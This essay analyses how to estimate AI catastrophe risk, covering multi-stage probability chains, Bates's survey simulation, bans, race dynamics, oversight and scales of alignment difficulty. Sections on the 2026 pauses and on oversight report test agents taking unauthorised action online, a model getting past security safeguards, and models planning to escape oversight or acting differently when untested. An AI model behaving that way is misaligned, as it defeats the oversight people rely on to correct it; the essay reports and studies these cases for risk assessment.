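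The first part repeats the point about the two safeguards. If one underlying fact makes several premises true together, each premise we assume should raise our confidence in the next.

The second part applies to some of Carlsmith's premises. Without strong commercial incentives, people might still build powerful AI out of scientific curiosity. And if alignment turned out to be easy, somebody might build a misaligned system anyway, through carelessness or because they believed a strange theory. If catastrophe can happen even when a premise is false, multiplying by that premise's probability leaves out part of the risk. Carlsmith could reply that these routes are much less likely than the main one. The omission would then be small, but the estimate would still be too low.

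Defenders of the method reply that the chain rule is true, so any error must come from the numbers or the list of stages. Yudkowsky had called one of Jeff Kaufman's posts, which broke down the chance that cryonics would work, a "ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman agrees that people can misuse the method but questions whether the method itself is a fallacy. Good forecasters break problems into stages. Refusing to do so doesn't protect against bias, because a single overall guess about AI catastrophe also has to be based on something, and that basis can be biased too.

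The reply is correct about the mathematics, but Yudkowsky's complaint is about how people choose the numbers, and it applies to survival paths as well. Four paths with a 50% chance each leave a 6.25% risk of catastrophe, and four more like them would reduce it to 0.4%. Long lists like the ones Yudkowsky mocked in his prediction market can therefore make the risk look too small. Each new path needs a low probability unless there is a good reason to think it would work in a world where all the others had failed.

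### Soares on what survival requires

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reverses the chain by treating survival as the narrow target. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) puts the probability of ruin from AGI within our lifetimes at more than 90%. He argues that "most of the outcome space is full of AGI ruin", although people often assumed that he must believe in a long and delicate story about how disaster will come about.

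In his simplified model, three things must go right. The world has to be in a state where some way of deploying AGI would prevent others from destroying the world. Researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment. And the organisation that builds the AGI has to be run well enough internally to deploy it safely. He calls ruin "disjunctive" because a failure in any one of these is enough to cause it. His estimate excludes the further danger of misuse.

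If three such requirements each have a 50% chance of being met (an invented figure), given that the earlier ones were met, the chance of survival is 12.5% and the chance of ruin is 87.5%. If ruin instead depends on six premises, at 60% each, its probability is about 5%. Each set of figures could seem reasonable on its own, but they can't both be right. Whichever outcome requires every step in the chain to hold will look unlikely.

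Soares is therefore open to a version of Yudkowsky's criticism. If technical difficulties delay AI for a century, humanity survives that century without solving alignment or running any laboratory well. If a treaty holds, the internal politics of AI companies may not matter much either. A list of requirements for survival is complete only if humanity cannot survive without them. Readers also complained that the post described Soares's beliefs at length but gave few reasons for them. The reply was that the post was mainly for people who already knew he was pessimistic and were puzzled by his claim that the risk was disjunctive.

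The two forms can be combined, since humanity needs only one path to work but each path may have several requirements. Alignment, for example, might require a technical solution, its adoption by every important developer, and continued success as the systems improve. Multiplying an 80% chance for each gives alignment about a 51% chance. If the 50% in the moderate optimist's column has to cover all three requirements, it is a more optimistic estimate than it looks. Much of the disagreement between Soares and the optimists is about how many requirements each path has, and whether meeting one makes it easier to meet the next.

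A forecaster can check for this kind of error by estimating the probability of both chains, one to catastrophe and one to survival. The two probabilities should add up to 100%. If they add up to 40%, the forecaster has probably missed some routes or given too little weight to how the steps are related.

### Bates's simulation

Bates, whose background is in health economics, argues that most estimates leave out the uncertainty in each step, and that including it makes a low-risk world more likely than people think. The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation whose estimate of catastrophe, given AGI, was 15%. Bates adapted Carlsmith's model to the Future Fund's question, which covers only catastrophes from out-of-control AI, given that someone builds AGI. Forty-two people from online communities concerned with AI risk answered a survey about each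 step. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert.

| Step, assuming the ones above | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the chance to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
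| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| All six multiplied together | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct answer to the whole question | 23.2% | 39.1% |

In both groups the direct answer is higher than the product, by about a quarter among all respondents and a third among the experts. Yudkowsky would predict a gap in this direction, but it is modest, and we can't tell from it which figure is closer to the truth.

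The third step also shows why we can't subtract the result from 100% to find the chance of survival. In futures that leave the chain there, somebody has told an AGI to do something catastrophic. The average answers imply that this happens in about 27% of all futures with AGI. Some of those attempts would presumably fail, but the rest would be catastrophes that the estimate leaves out.

For the simulation, Bates borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used in 2018 to explain why we see no aliens. The computer picks a random respondent's answer to the first question, then a random respondent's answer to the second (usually a different person's), and so on through all six. It multiplies the six answers to get one artificial forecast. Bates produced 5,000 of these.

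About half of them put the risk below 3%, and roughly 5% put it at 50% or more. The simple average was about 9.6%. Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is a different average, the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, we divide each probability by the probability that the event won't happen, which gives the odds, then average the logarithms of the odds and convert the result back into a probability.

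A typical forecast can be far below the average one because high and low answers don't cancel out when we multiply. In Bates's example, four steps at 60% followed by one at 10% give a running product of about 1%, and even a 100% on the remaining step can't raise it. Suppose instead that there are two steps, each independently equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The risk is then equally likely to be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. Three of the four cases are below 10%, but the average is 25%, mostly because of the 81% case.

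Bates concludes that we should stop planning for a single moderate risk and put much more effort into finding out whether we live in a low-risk world or a high-risk one. The most informative question would be whether people could contain a misaligned AGI, which also accounts for most of the difference between the experts and everyone else. This advice is sensible however we average the forecasts, because a 10% risk could mean moderate danger in every world we might be in, or very little danger in most of them and extreme danger in the rest.

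The headline figure of 1.6% is much harder to defend. If the 5,000 results describe worlds we might live in, as Bates says, then the overall probability of catastrophe is their simple average, 9.6%. In the example with two steps, 400 worlds split equally among the four cases would produce about 100 catastrophes, so a person who doesn't know which world they are in faces a 25% risk, even though 9% is more typical. Bates's own results rule out 1.6% on this reading, because if 5% of worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the average.

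There are good reasons to pool forecasters' opinions using the geometric mean of odds, and the method has done well in some tests. But if the 5,000 results are opinions, half of them being below 3% describes how opinions are spread, not the chance that our world is safe.

Mixing answers from different people causes a second problem. Suppose one forecaster gives 95% at all six steps and another gives 20% at all six (invented figures). Multiplying each forecaster's answers gives about 74% and almost zero, which average 37%. If we instead pick each answer at random from either forecaster, the average falls to about 4%. The two forecasters probably disagree about something basic that affects every step, and mixing their answers destroys that pattern. Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated, though the correlations in the survey were fairly weak. Even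 so, keeping each respondent's six answers together gives a simple average of about 17%, compared with 9.6% after mixing. The comparison isn't exact because some respondents skipped questions.

The result also depends heavily on a few very low answers. Removing the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question raises it from 1.6% to about 7%. In Bates's own checks, which used only the experts or adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers, the share of forecasts below 3% fell from about half to between 35% and 40%.

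The last objection is to the model itself. Bates assumes that catastrophe requires six things to happen and that only one AGI matters, but concedes that containing one AGI might not mean containing the next. If Bates had applied the same procedure to a chain of requirements for survival like Soares's, with answers as widely spread, most of the simulated forecasts would have given survival a very low probability, and the conclusion would have been that we probably live in a high-risk world.

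## Survival without solved alignment: stalled progress, bans and oversight

Three of the four paths (a technical plateau, a ban and oversight) could save humanity even if nobody learns how to align powerful AI. Each would have to last for a very long time, but most of the evidence for them covers only a few years.

### Could progress stall?

The boldest argument for a technical plateau is that the idea of superintelligence doesn't make sense. Intelligence covers many abilities, such as learning, planning and using language, and there may be no single scale on which they add up. AI could then beat people at any number of particular tasks without being more intelligent overall. Cappelen and colleagues mention a reply from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagines a being that has the same thoughts as a human but computes a trillion times faster. That being would be a superintelligence whether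 or not intelligence has a single scale.

Even if the argument were right, AI could still be dangerous. Millions of systems with roughly human abilities might come to run much of the economy and many weapons, and then compete with people for control. To keep people safe, a technical plateau would also have to rule out systems that a terrorist group could use to destroy humanity. Progress would therefore have to stop fairly early, probably before AI reaches human level in every area.

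A more modest argument is that present methods will stop producing progress. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has prominently argued that making language models larger will not give them the ability to plan, so human-level AI would need a new kind of design. There may also be too little human writing left to train on, and models may learn badly from text that other models produce. The scaling laws are evidence against this argument, because they describe how accuracy has improved predictably as developers used more computing power for training.

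AI has also begun to speed up its own development. A November 2026 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. This makes a stall in the next few years less likely, but the study covers only one company, and Anthropic's head, Amodei, says that current models can't yet build their successors without human involvement. If there is a scientific barrier, faster research would also reach it sooner.

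Most of the sceptics' arguments concern decades, while a technical plateau has to last for thousands of years. If progress stopped and each later decade had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of a breakthrough that restarted it, the stall would have about a 60% chance of lasting a century and a 0.6% chance of lasting a thousand years.

If AI progress stalled, decades without a breakthrough would be only weak evidence that the barrier was permanent. Suppose that when progress stops, we give a 10% chance to a permanent barrier and a 90% chance to a temporary one that has a 5% chance of being overcome each decade. After 50 years without progress, the probability of a permanent barrier would rise only to about 13%, because a temporary barrier would also have had a 77% chance of lasting that long.

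An explanation of why no method could get past the barrier would be better evidence. METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete and the research group Epoch AI's index of general capability could both reveal a stall. If both stayed flat for several years while spending on computing kept rising, a plateau of some length would become much more likely. If they flattened because investors had lost interest, that would be weaker evidence of a technical barrier.

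### The race problem

A ban can last for thousands of years only if nobody powerful wants to break it. Governments could permit current systems and forbid stronger ones, but the line between them would be unclear. Forbidding all machine learning would be clearer but much more costly. The most practical target may be the specialised chips that developers use to train large models, since these are scarce and very hard to make. Governments could monitor how buyers use them, or forbid making chips above a certain computing power.

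The main obstacle is that AI development is a race. In a simple example, two companies would each gain 8 units of value by continuing their research. Each one that continues adds 5 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe in which both companies would lose 100 units each. The table gives the first company's expected result.

| Invented figures | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
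| Company stops | 0 | −5 |
| Company continues | +3 | −2 |

The company is 3 units better off if it continues, whatever its rival does. The same is true of the rival, so both continue and each loses 2 units, although neither would have lost anything if both had stopped. Everyone else bears the same 10% risk without the profits.

The result depends on how dangerous the companies think their work is. A company that thought its own research added more than 8 points of risk would stop even if its rival didn't. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think the danger is far greater than that, consider a worldwide halt feasible. According to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, they believe that leaders in China, Russia and the United States all have an interest in not dying "along with their families", and that a similar interest has so far prevented nuclear war.

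But leaders must first be convinced. Cappelen and colleagues quote an interview from April 2024 in which Amodei said that industries will accept sacrifices in an emergency, and added, "Right now, we don't have an emergency." While agreement is delayed, people build AI into more of their work and private lives, so giving it up becomes a greater sacrifice. In the example, this means that the 8 units grow.

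Public debate might persuade governments to ban stronger AI even without a disaster, as it helped to end chattel slavery. Rulers might also ban it to protect a social order that favours them. Cappelen and colleagues even consider a ban that AI systems persuade us to adopt so that they aren't replaced by improved versions.

Vredenburgh doubts that reflection will be enough. Each new AI system adds only a little risk and may bring large benefits, so a politician who judges one system at a time will never find a reason to stop, even when applying the precautionary principle, which roughly forbids policies that are sufficiently likely to cause very serious harm. Cappelen and colleagues reply that each year of development also makes later development harder to refuse, and that a careful decision-maker would take this into account, but they agree with her about how politics is likely to go.

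### Accidents and the Crucial Scenario

Cappelen and colleagues regard accidents as one of the most plausible routes to a ban. An accident could convince people that AI is dangerous and give rival governments something obvious to agree on, such as forbidding the capability that caused it. It could lead to a ban only if an AI system were clearly to blame and the cause did not look like a flaw that engineers could fix.

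The accident must also be large enough to make a difference but not so large that it is unlikely to happen. Small accidents are likely, but they change little.

| Accident (invented figures) | Chance that it happens | Chance that it leads to a lasting ban | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Kills thousands | 20% | 15% | 3% |
| Kills millions | 4% | 50% | 2% |

A near miss might have the same effect without any deaths, if people believed that disaster had been close.

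Harm caused by a technology has only sometimes held it back. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima made nuclear reactors much harder to build. Yet cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution kills about seven million, and no government has generally banned cars or polluting machines. Even where accidents did hold back a technology, they have not done so for anything like a thousand years.

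In Cappelen and colleagues' Crucial Scenario, preventing an accident saves a small city in 2030 but also removes a chance of a ban. Suppose losing the city would have raised the chance of a lasting ban by 2 percentage points, and such a ban would have removed a 20% risk of extinction. Saving the city then adds 0.4 percentage points to the risk of extinction, or 32 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. If losing the city would have raised the chance of a ban by only 0.01 points, saving it adds 160,000 expected deaths, about the population of a small city.

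Nobody can estimate that effect precisely enough to tell these cases apart. It could even be negative, if a frightened government decided to build powerful AI in secret before its enemies did. The scenario is therefore of little use in judging whether any particular accident is worth preventing.

Vredenburgh also objects on moral grounds that a regulator who keeps safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident is treating the accident's victims as a mere means to help others. On some moral views, a regulator who keeps the rules weak for economic growth avoids this charge. But then nobody is aiming for an accident that is bad enough to cause a ban and mild enough to survive, so humanity's survival is left largely to luck.

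Cappelen and colleagues answer that they don't support causing accidents. They want people to work hard for a ban after an accident, and to hold the whole industry responsible instead of a few bad actors. This is a fair reply to the charge of using people. There is also a practical reason to keep preventing accidents. Sterri and Skjelbred point out in *Automation and Its Discontents* that people who did nothing to prevent an accident will not be very convincing when they campaign on it.

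Sterri and Skjelbred's larger worry is that a useful accident may never come. Companies that profit from AI can blame a few deaths on a technical glitch, while a near-existential disaster might come too late for anyone to regain control. A misaligned system might also behave well until it was powerful enough to win, giving no warning. Vredenburgh makes a related point about the gradual dangers she compares to the financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks that ran short of cash could borrow from other banks, so their difficulties did not lead to stricter rules. She suggests testing how well society would withstand shocks involving AI, as central banks now test financial institutions.

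Sterri and Skjelbred would rely on unemployment instead. If AI replaced workers quickly in many countries, unions could demand a worldwide freeze, and mass job losses are hard to dismiss as a glitch. The losses would have to come quickly, since workers who lose their jobs gradually may blame themselves for not learning new skills. The strategy might therefore mean allowing or even encouraging rapid automation, which they admit is ethically dubious. It could also bring authoritarian governments to power and make international cooperation harder.

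Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of labour unrest permanently ending automation in an industry. The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol under an old law inspired partly by fears for jobs. Unrest also tends to stay within national borders. A European ban would do little to slow the United States or China, and Europe's economy would fall behind. Rapid automation would also make people dependent on AI sooner, which could weaken the case for a ban in their eyes.

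### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents under test were involved in a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had joined OpenAI in temporarily halting some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Both companies acted after agents in test environments took unauthorised action on the internet. Later that month, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had got past security safeguards and gained access to the internet.

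Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the stage that gives a model its basic abilities. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, announced the delay on 30 November and said that no incident had prompted it. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

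These events partly support the case for a cultural plateau, because near misses that killed nobody led two leading companies to stop some of their work despite the commercial cost. Amodei, who saw no emergency in 2024, now wants Congress to impose safety rules and let individual states go further.

But the pauses were short and voluntary. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's delay was six weeks or more and that smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, although its leader, Amodei, openly wants to slow down and had recommended 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors, which is an example of the race problem.

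The companies have also largely treated the incidents as Sterri and Skjelbred would predict, as problems to fix before continuing. Amodei's proposed law would let a regulator block the release of a model that proved too dangerous, but companies could keep building powerful AI under supervision. Governments have been even more reluctant to impose limits. The White House's accord with AI companies is voluntary, and the United States and China have agreed only to a dialogue, which falls far short of a treaty.

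The events of 2026 should therefore raise our estimate of the chance of further pauses and regulation much more than that of a permanent ban. A binding limit on training, with compliance open to outside inspection in both the United States and China, would be much stronger evidence that a permanent ban is becoming more likely, especially if the limit survived a change of government in Washington.

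A temporary pause can still help the other paths. Sterri and Skjelbred consider temporary bans useful partly because they give researchers more time to work on alignment and oversight. The alignment fan from the previous section gave alignment a 50% chance if both plateaus failed. If a pause raised this to 60% and changed nothing else, the total risk would fall from 21.6% to about 17.3%. Forecasters should count that benefit under alignment, since the pause did not last.

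### Can oversight work for long enough?

People might oversee a powerful AI system by studying its internal workings, building lie detectors that compare what it says with what it seems to believe, or installing a reliable way to shut it down. All these safeguards are fallible, because a human supervisor can miss a warning, a programmer can introduce a bug into the monitoring software, and a shutdown switch can fail.

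Small failure rates matter because oversight has to work for so long. For a 90% chance of surviving 3,000 years, the risk of catastrophe can't average more than about 1 in 28,000 a year. If the risk comes from a thousand systems that fail independently, the risk from each must stay below about 1 in 28 million a year. Nobody has yet had powerful AI systems for long enough to demonstrate a rate that low from their safety record.

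A natural reply to the argument from accumulating risk is that better AI will also improve oversight. If the risk were 2% in the first decade and halved every decade after that (invented figures), the total would never exceed 4%. The argument depends on the risk not continuing to shrink like this.

Cappelen and colleagues expect the risk to fluctuate. New abilities will sometimes appear before anyone has learned to control them, and those periods could be enough to destroy humanity even if safety keeps ahead of capabilities most of the time. If one year in every 50 carries a 5% risk and the others carry none, humanity has less than a 5% chance of surviving 3,000 years. They also think that success would encourage developers to take more risks. Somebody will be tempted to accept slightly less control over a perfectly controlled system, because that could probably make it much more powerful.

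The main question is whether the dangerous periods keep coming. They might stop if AI reached the limits of what is useful, or if safety tools became good enough to handle new abilities in advance. One approach, called scalable oversight, uses a trusted AI system to check a more capable one, which could then help to check the next. Cappelen and colleagues suggest judging its chances by its record so far, which makes this argument easier to test than most others about oversight.

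The argument from accumulating risk applies less clearly to a world with many rival AI systems. Dung compares such a world to the position of humans today, where no single person has been able to destroy humanity and large groups that wanted to would find it hard to cooperate. If no AI system could destroy humanity alone, failing to catch one would not be fatal. But Cappelen and colleagues expect the balance to fluctuate in such a world too.

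The incidents of 2026 are evidence both for and against relying on oversight. People discovered what the agents had done and were able to halt the training, which is part of what oversight requires. But by then the agents had already acted outside their permitted limits, and that would be too late with a system capable of destroying humanity. During its pause, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety, monitoring and related work and began training sensitive models on isolated computers. It also fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to UA.News. These changes should make its oversight more reliable, but the number of fixes also gives some idea of how many weak points there were.

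Reading a model's written reasoning is one of the more promising ways to catch problems early. In experiments that Cappelen and colleagues cite in their replies, researchers gave leading models a place to record their reasoning and found that some planned to escape oversight. In another experiment, a model behaved differently when it thought it was outside the test. Written reasoning is therefore useful when it reveals a plan, but finding no plan there is weaker evidence that the model doesn't have one.

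Outside checks would help show how much developers miss. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices, and Amodei wants the law to require independent assessors with the same access as employees. If assessors regularly find dangerous behaviour that developers overlooked, the estimate for oversight should fall. It should rise if developers catch nearly all the problems that assessors plant as tests, before any harm occurs, and keep doing so as their models become more capable.

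## How hard alignment might be

Humanity's chance of surviving through alignment depends on how hard alignment is, and *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024) reports no consensus on that. Some researchers nevertheless plan around one firm view. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) recommends treating a wide range of difficulties as plausible, because even the near-term behaviour of AI systems has been very hard to predict. This amounts to holding a difficulty distribution, which spreads credence over how much work alignment will need and of what kind.

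Anthropic described three scenarios for how hard alignment might be. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely enough to align advanced AI, and the main dangers are misuse, widespread automation and shifts in international power. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves or choose its values, so they must not build one. Anthropic did not say how likely it thought each scenario was.

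Anthropic has warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Good behaviour in current models is therefore weak evidence that alignment is easy. To use invented figures, suppose the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios are equally likely, and we expect well-behaved models 90% of the time in the first and 60% of the time in the second. Seeing well-behaved models should then raise the probability of the optimistic scenario only from 50% to 60%. For this reason, Anthropic wants better ways to measure how safe a system is, as well as to make it safe. If safety techniques keep failing, good measurements could convince other people that the problem is insoluble.

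### Olah's scale

Later in 2023 Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a graph of these views. Its horizontal axis shows the difficulty of alignment, with five labels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. Apollo was the American programme that landed people on the Moon. P versus NP is a mathematical problem, open since 1971, about whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check.

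Each view is a curve that is higher at the difficulties its holders think are more likely. Anthropic's curve peaks between the steam engine and Apollo, with a second, smaller peak near "impossible". A single best guess can't express this view, because it would either leave out one of the peaks or fall between them, where the curve is low.

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, still held a view close to that curve in November 2025. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he wrote that it was still very possible that alignment was about as hard as the Apollo program. He was somewhat sceptical that it was as hard as P versus NP, though he thought it could come close.

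The labels are easy to remember but vague about which research would be enough at each point, so two people could both choose "Apollo" and have quite different work in mind.

### Martin's ten levels

Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) defines each level by the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly.

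| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, as long as nobody gives the system a clearly bad goal |
| 2 | Careful training on human ratings of the system's behaviour |
| 3 | The same, with an AI supplying extra ratings to cover unusual cases |
| 4 | Scalable oversight (AI helping people to check AI) |
| 5 | Scalable oversight, improved by AI systems that do research on it |
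| 6 | Oversight that also inspects the system's internal workings for signs of deception |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how AI systems generalise from their training |
| 9 | A new kind of AI to replace deep learning, the basis of present systems |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

The levels add two thresholds to Olah's scale. After level 3, behaving well when people check is no longer enough, because a system that understands its situation and earns perfect human ratings has probably learned to produce what the raters want to see. After level 7, Martin assumes what Soares calls a "sharp left turn", in which a system suddenly becomes so much more capable that earlier methods stop working and nobody can experiment on it safely.

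The scale is ordinal, so the steps aren't equal. Martin's rough impression is that the jumps from level 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8 are big. He ordered the techniques by how many problems they would solve, and doesn't know how much work each would take. Inspecting a system's internal workings (level 6) might turn out to take less work than scalable oversight (level 4).

The required level can also rise as AI improves. In 2023, Martin thought models like GPT-4 plausibly needed alignment methods between levels 2 and 3, which developers were using, but that the next model might need level 5. On this view, a method that works today may not work on the next model, so developers have to keep their alignment methods ahead of their most capable systems.

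People can agree about all of this and still disagree about the difficulty level, because they expect aligned AI to do different jobs. A technique might have to work on systems of any intelligence, or only on one capable enough to reduce the remaining danger, for instance by improving cyberdefence or doing alignment research. Martin cites Jan Leike, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, who knows of no technique that would work at every level of intelligence but thinks we only need one that can align an automated alignment researcher. Someone who thinks the first aligned system must be able to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one will usually choose a higher difficulty level than Leike, even if they agree about what each technique can do.

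### An even spread over orders of magnitude

We need a measure of effort to turn a difficulty distribution into probabilities. The usual choice is the person-year, one person working full-time for a year.

Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a way to reason about one-off problems when we don't know how hard they are, even to within a factor of ten. He assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty, D, and stays completely unsolved until the total effort put into it reaches D, when it is solved. This is a simplification, because some people's work contributes more than others' and researchers can be lucky.

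If we are as ignorant as this about D, we shouldn't be confident that it lies in any particular tenfold range. Cotton-Barratt suggests, as a rough test, that no range from X to 10X should get more than 30% of our credence. Someone who is sure that the problem is soluble must then spread their credence over more than three such ranges. If the distribution is also fairly smooth, we can approximate it by giving every tenfold range between a lower limit *x* and an upper limit *y* the same probability. Mathematicians call this a log-uniform distribution. The chance of success by the time people have spent *z* is then:

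P(solved by *z*) = log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*)

Within those limits, the probability of success grows with the logarithm of total effort. Each doubling of effort raises that probability by the same amount, whether it takes the total from 1,000 to 2,000 person-years or from 1 million to 2 million.

This version assumes that a solution exists, but for alignment we also need to give some credence to there being none. Suppose we give 20% to alignment being insoluble and spread the other 80% evenly over the four factors of ten between 1,000 and 10 million person-years (invented figures). Each factor of ten then gets 20%.

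Suppose people have spent 10,000 person-years on alignment without success. We can then rule out difficulties between 1,000 and 10,000 person-years, which had 20% of our credence. We divide the remaining probabilities by 0.8 so that they add up to 100% again. The probability that alignment is insoluble rises from 20% to 25%, as does the probability of each of the three remaining tenfold ranges. Doubling the total effort covers log₁₀(2), or about 30%, of a tenfold range, so another 10,000 person-years would have a 30% × 25%, or 7.5%, chance of success.

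The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of effort.

| Person-years spent without success | Chance that alignment is insoluble | Chance that the next doubling succeeds | Chance that the next 1,000 person-years succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 6% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 25% | 7.5% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 33% | 10% | 0.14% |
| 1 million | 50% | 15% | 0.02% |

With logarithmic returns, early work is much more valuable per person than late work. An extra 1,000 person-years is worth about 50 times as much after 10,000 person-years of work as after a million. A small field can therefore greatly improve its chances by growing.

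The next doubling becomes more likely to succeed as failures accumulate because we assumed that any soluble version of the problem takes at most 10 million person-years, and each failure brings us closer to that limit. The related Pareto distribution has no upper limit, and under it the chance per doubling stays the same however long people have failed. Cotton-Barratt prefers the version with limits partly because an upper limit is easier to guess than the shape of a Pareto distribution's tail.

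The starting figures affect the next doubling's chance of success less than one might expect. Someone who began with a 50% chance that alignment is insoluble would raise it to 57% after the first 10,000 person-years, and would give the next doubling a 4.3% chance of success instead of 7.5%. The two people expect very different final outcomes, but would roughly agree on whether another 10,000 person-years is worthwhile.

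Thomas Kwa makes a more general version of this point in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022). His baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved each time effort doubles. If a problem were ten times less tractable, people would have to multiply their effort by about a thousand to get a 10% chance of solving it. Kwa thinks few problems that are soluble in theory are this intractable.

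### When the even spread is wrong

The even spread represents ignorance, so anyone who knows something about the problem should use a different one. A comment on Kwa's post gives the example of COVID-19 vaccines. When the disease appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine, but it was clear that going from $1 million to $2 million wouldn't be enough to develop one and distribute it to billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion might be. Kwa himself mentions clearing a pile of rubbish from a garden, where every hour of work removes about the same amount.

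He also excludes problems that nobody has any idea how to attack. Physicists don't work on teleportation, because present physics offers no way to start and the true laws may forbid it. Some pessimists think alignment is a similar problem, and they would reject the 7.5% even if they accepted the rest of the calculation.

People might also fail to recognise a solution to alignment. Cotton-Barratt's update on past failure applies only if we would have noticed a solution, but nobody can yet test present techniques on a superintelligent system, so one of them might already be good enough without anyone knowing. If we had only a 50% chance of noticing a solution, then after 10,000 person-years without a recognised one, there would be an 11% chance that the problem was already solved, a 22% chance that it was insoluble, and a 6.7% chance that the next doubling of effort would solve it. Developers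 could also make the more dangerous mistake of believing they had solved the problem when they had only hidden it.

### Dearnaley's person-years

Roger Dearnaley tried to put numbers on Olah's labels in *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026). He interpreted "steam engine" as making steam engines safe, because engineers had effective engines long before they could stop them from exploding and killing people. He asked AI models to estimate how much work each project had taken.

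| Project | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000 to 30,000 |
| Apollo, including earlier rocketry from 1903 | 3.3 to 3.7 million |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000 to 6,000 |
| AI alignment and safety, so far | 3,600 to 27,000 |

On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the range for alignment is about 10,000, which is the figure in the worked example. Dearnaley then asked how far the older projects had got after a similar amount of work.

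| Person-years spent | Steam-engine safety | Rocketry |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | About 1870: the outline of a solution was clear, but 75% to 88% of the work remained | 1945: V-2 rockets had flown 200 miles |
| 10,000 | 1880 to 1890: close to done | About 1950: American teams had test-fired captured V-2s |
| 27,000 | After 1895: almost done, or done | 1954: an American test missile flew 200 miles and crashed |

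Dearnaley thinks very few alignment researchers would call their field nearly finished, so alignment is probably harder than steam-engine safety. But he thinks it is further along than rocketry was in 1954, when most informed people would have expected a Moon landing to be decades or generations away. He therefore puts alignment between the two and guesses it is 10% to 20% done.

If people have spent 10,000 person-years on alignment and are 10% to 20% done, the total will be 50,000 to 100,000 person-years. Using the full range for past work widens this to 18,000 to 270,000. The even spread in the worked example gives that wider range only about a 29% chance, so anyone who believes the total most likely falls there needs good evidence of how much progress the field has made. People disagree about whether present systems provide that evidence.

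A total of 100,000 person-years would still be hard to reach quickly. With 10,000 already spent, finishing in ten years would take an average of 9,000 people working full-time. Dearnaley expects powerful AI to arrive before the field can finish at its present rate, and wants the field to more than double its growth. AI systems might eventually contribute millions of person-years of research, but he thinks trustworthy people would still have to plan and check the work.

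### How far to trust these estimates

The estimates of past alignment work came from language models. ChatGPT's highest estimate was 12,000 to 26,000 person-years, while two comparable estimates from Claude went no higher than 12,000. The main difference was how much each model added to one published count of full-time safety researchers, which used strict criteria. Dearnaley couldn't find a clear reason for this difference, so he combined the lowest and highest figures. The resulting range is wide, but it could still be wrong if all the models share an error.

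The comparison between projects is also uneven. Dearnaley counted only safety work on steam engines but nearly all the work on rockets, because he found it hard to separate the safety of a Moon rocket from the rest of its engineering. This makes Apollo look larger by comparison. Boiler inspectors also account for 10,000 to 20,000 of the person-years on steam-engine safety, but their work is routine, and Cotton-Barratt's argument is about problems that people need to solve only once. Without the inspectors, steam-engine safety took roughly 5,000 to 10,000 person-years. If alignment is still far from finished after about 10,000 person-years, this supports Dearnaley's view that alignment is harder, but it also changes the dates in his comparison.

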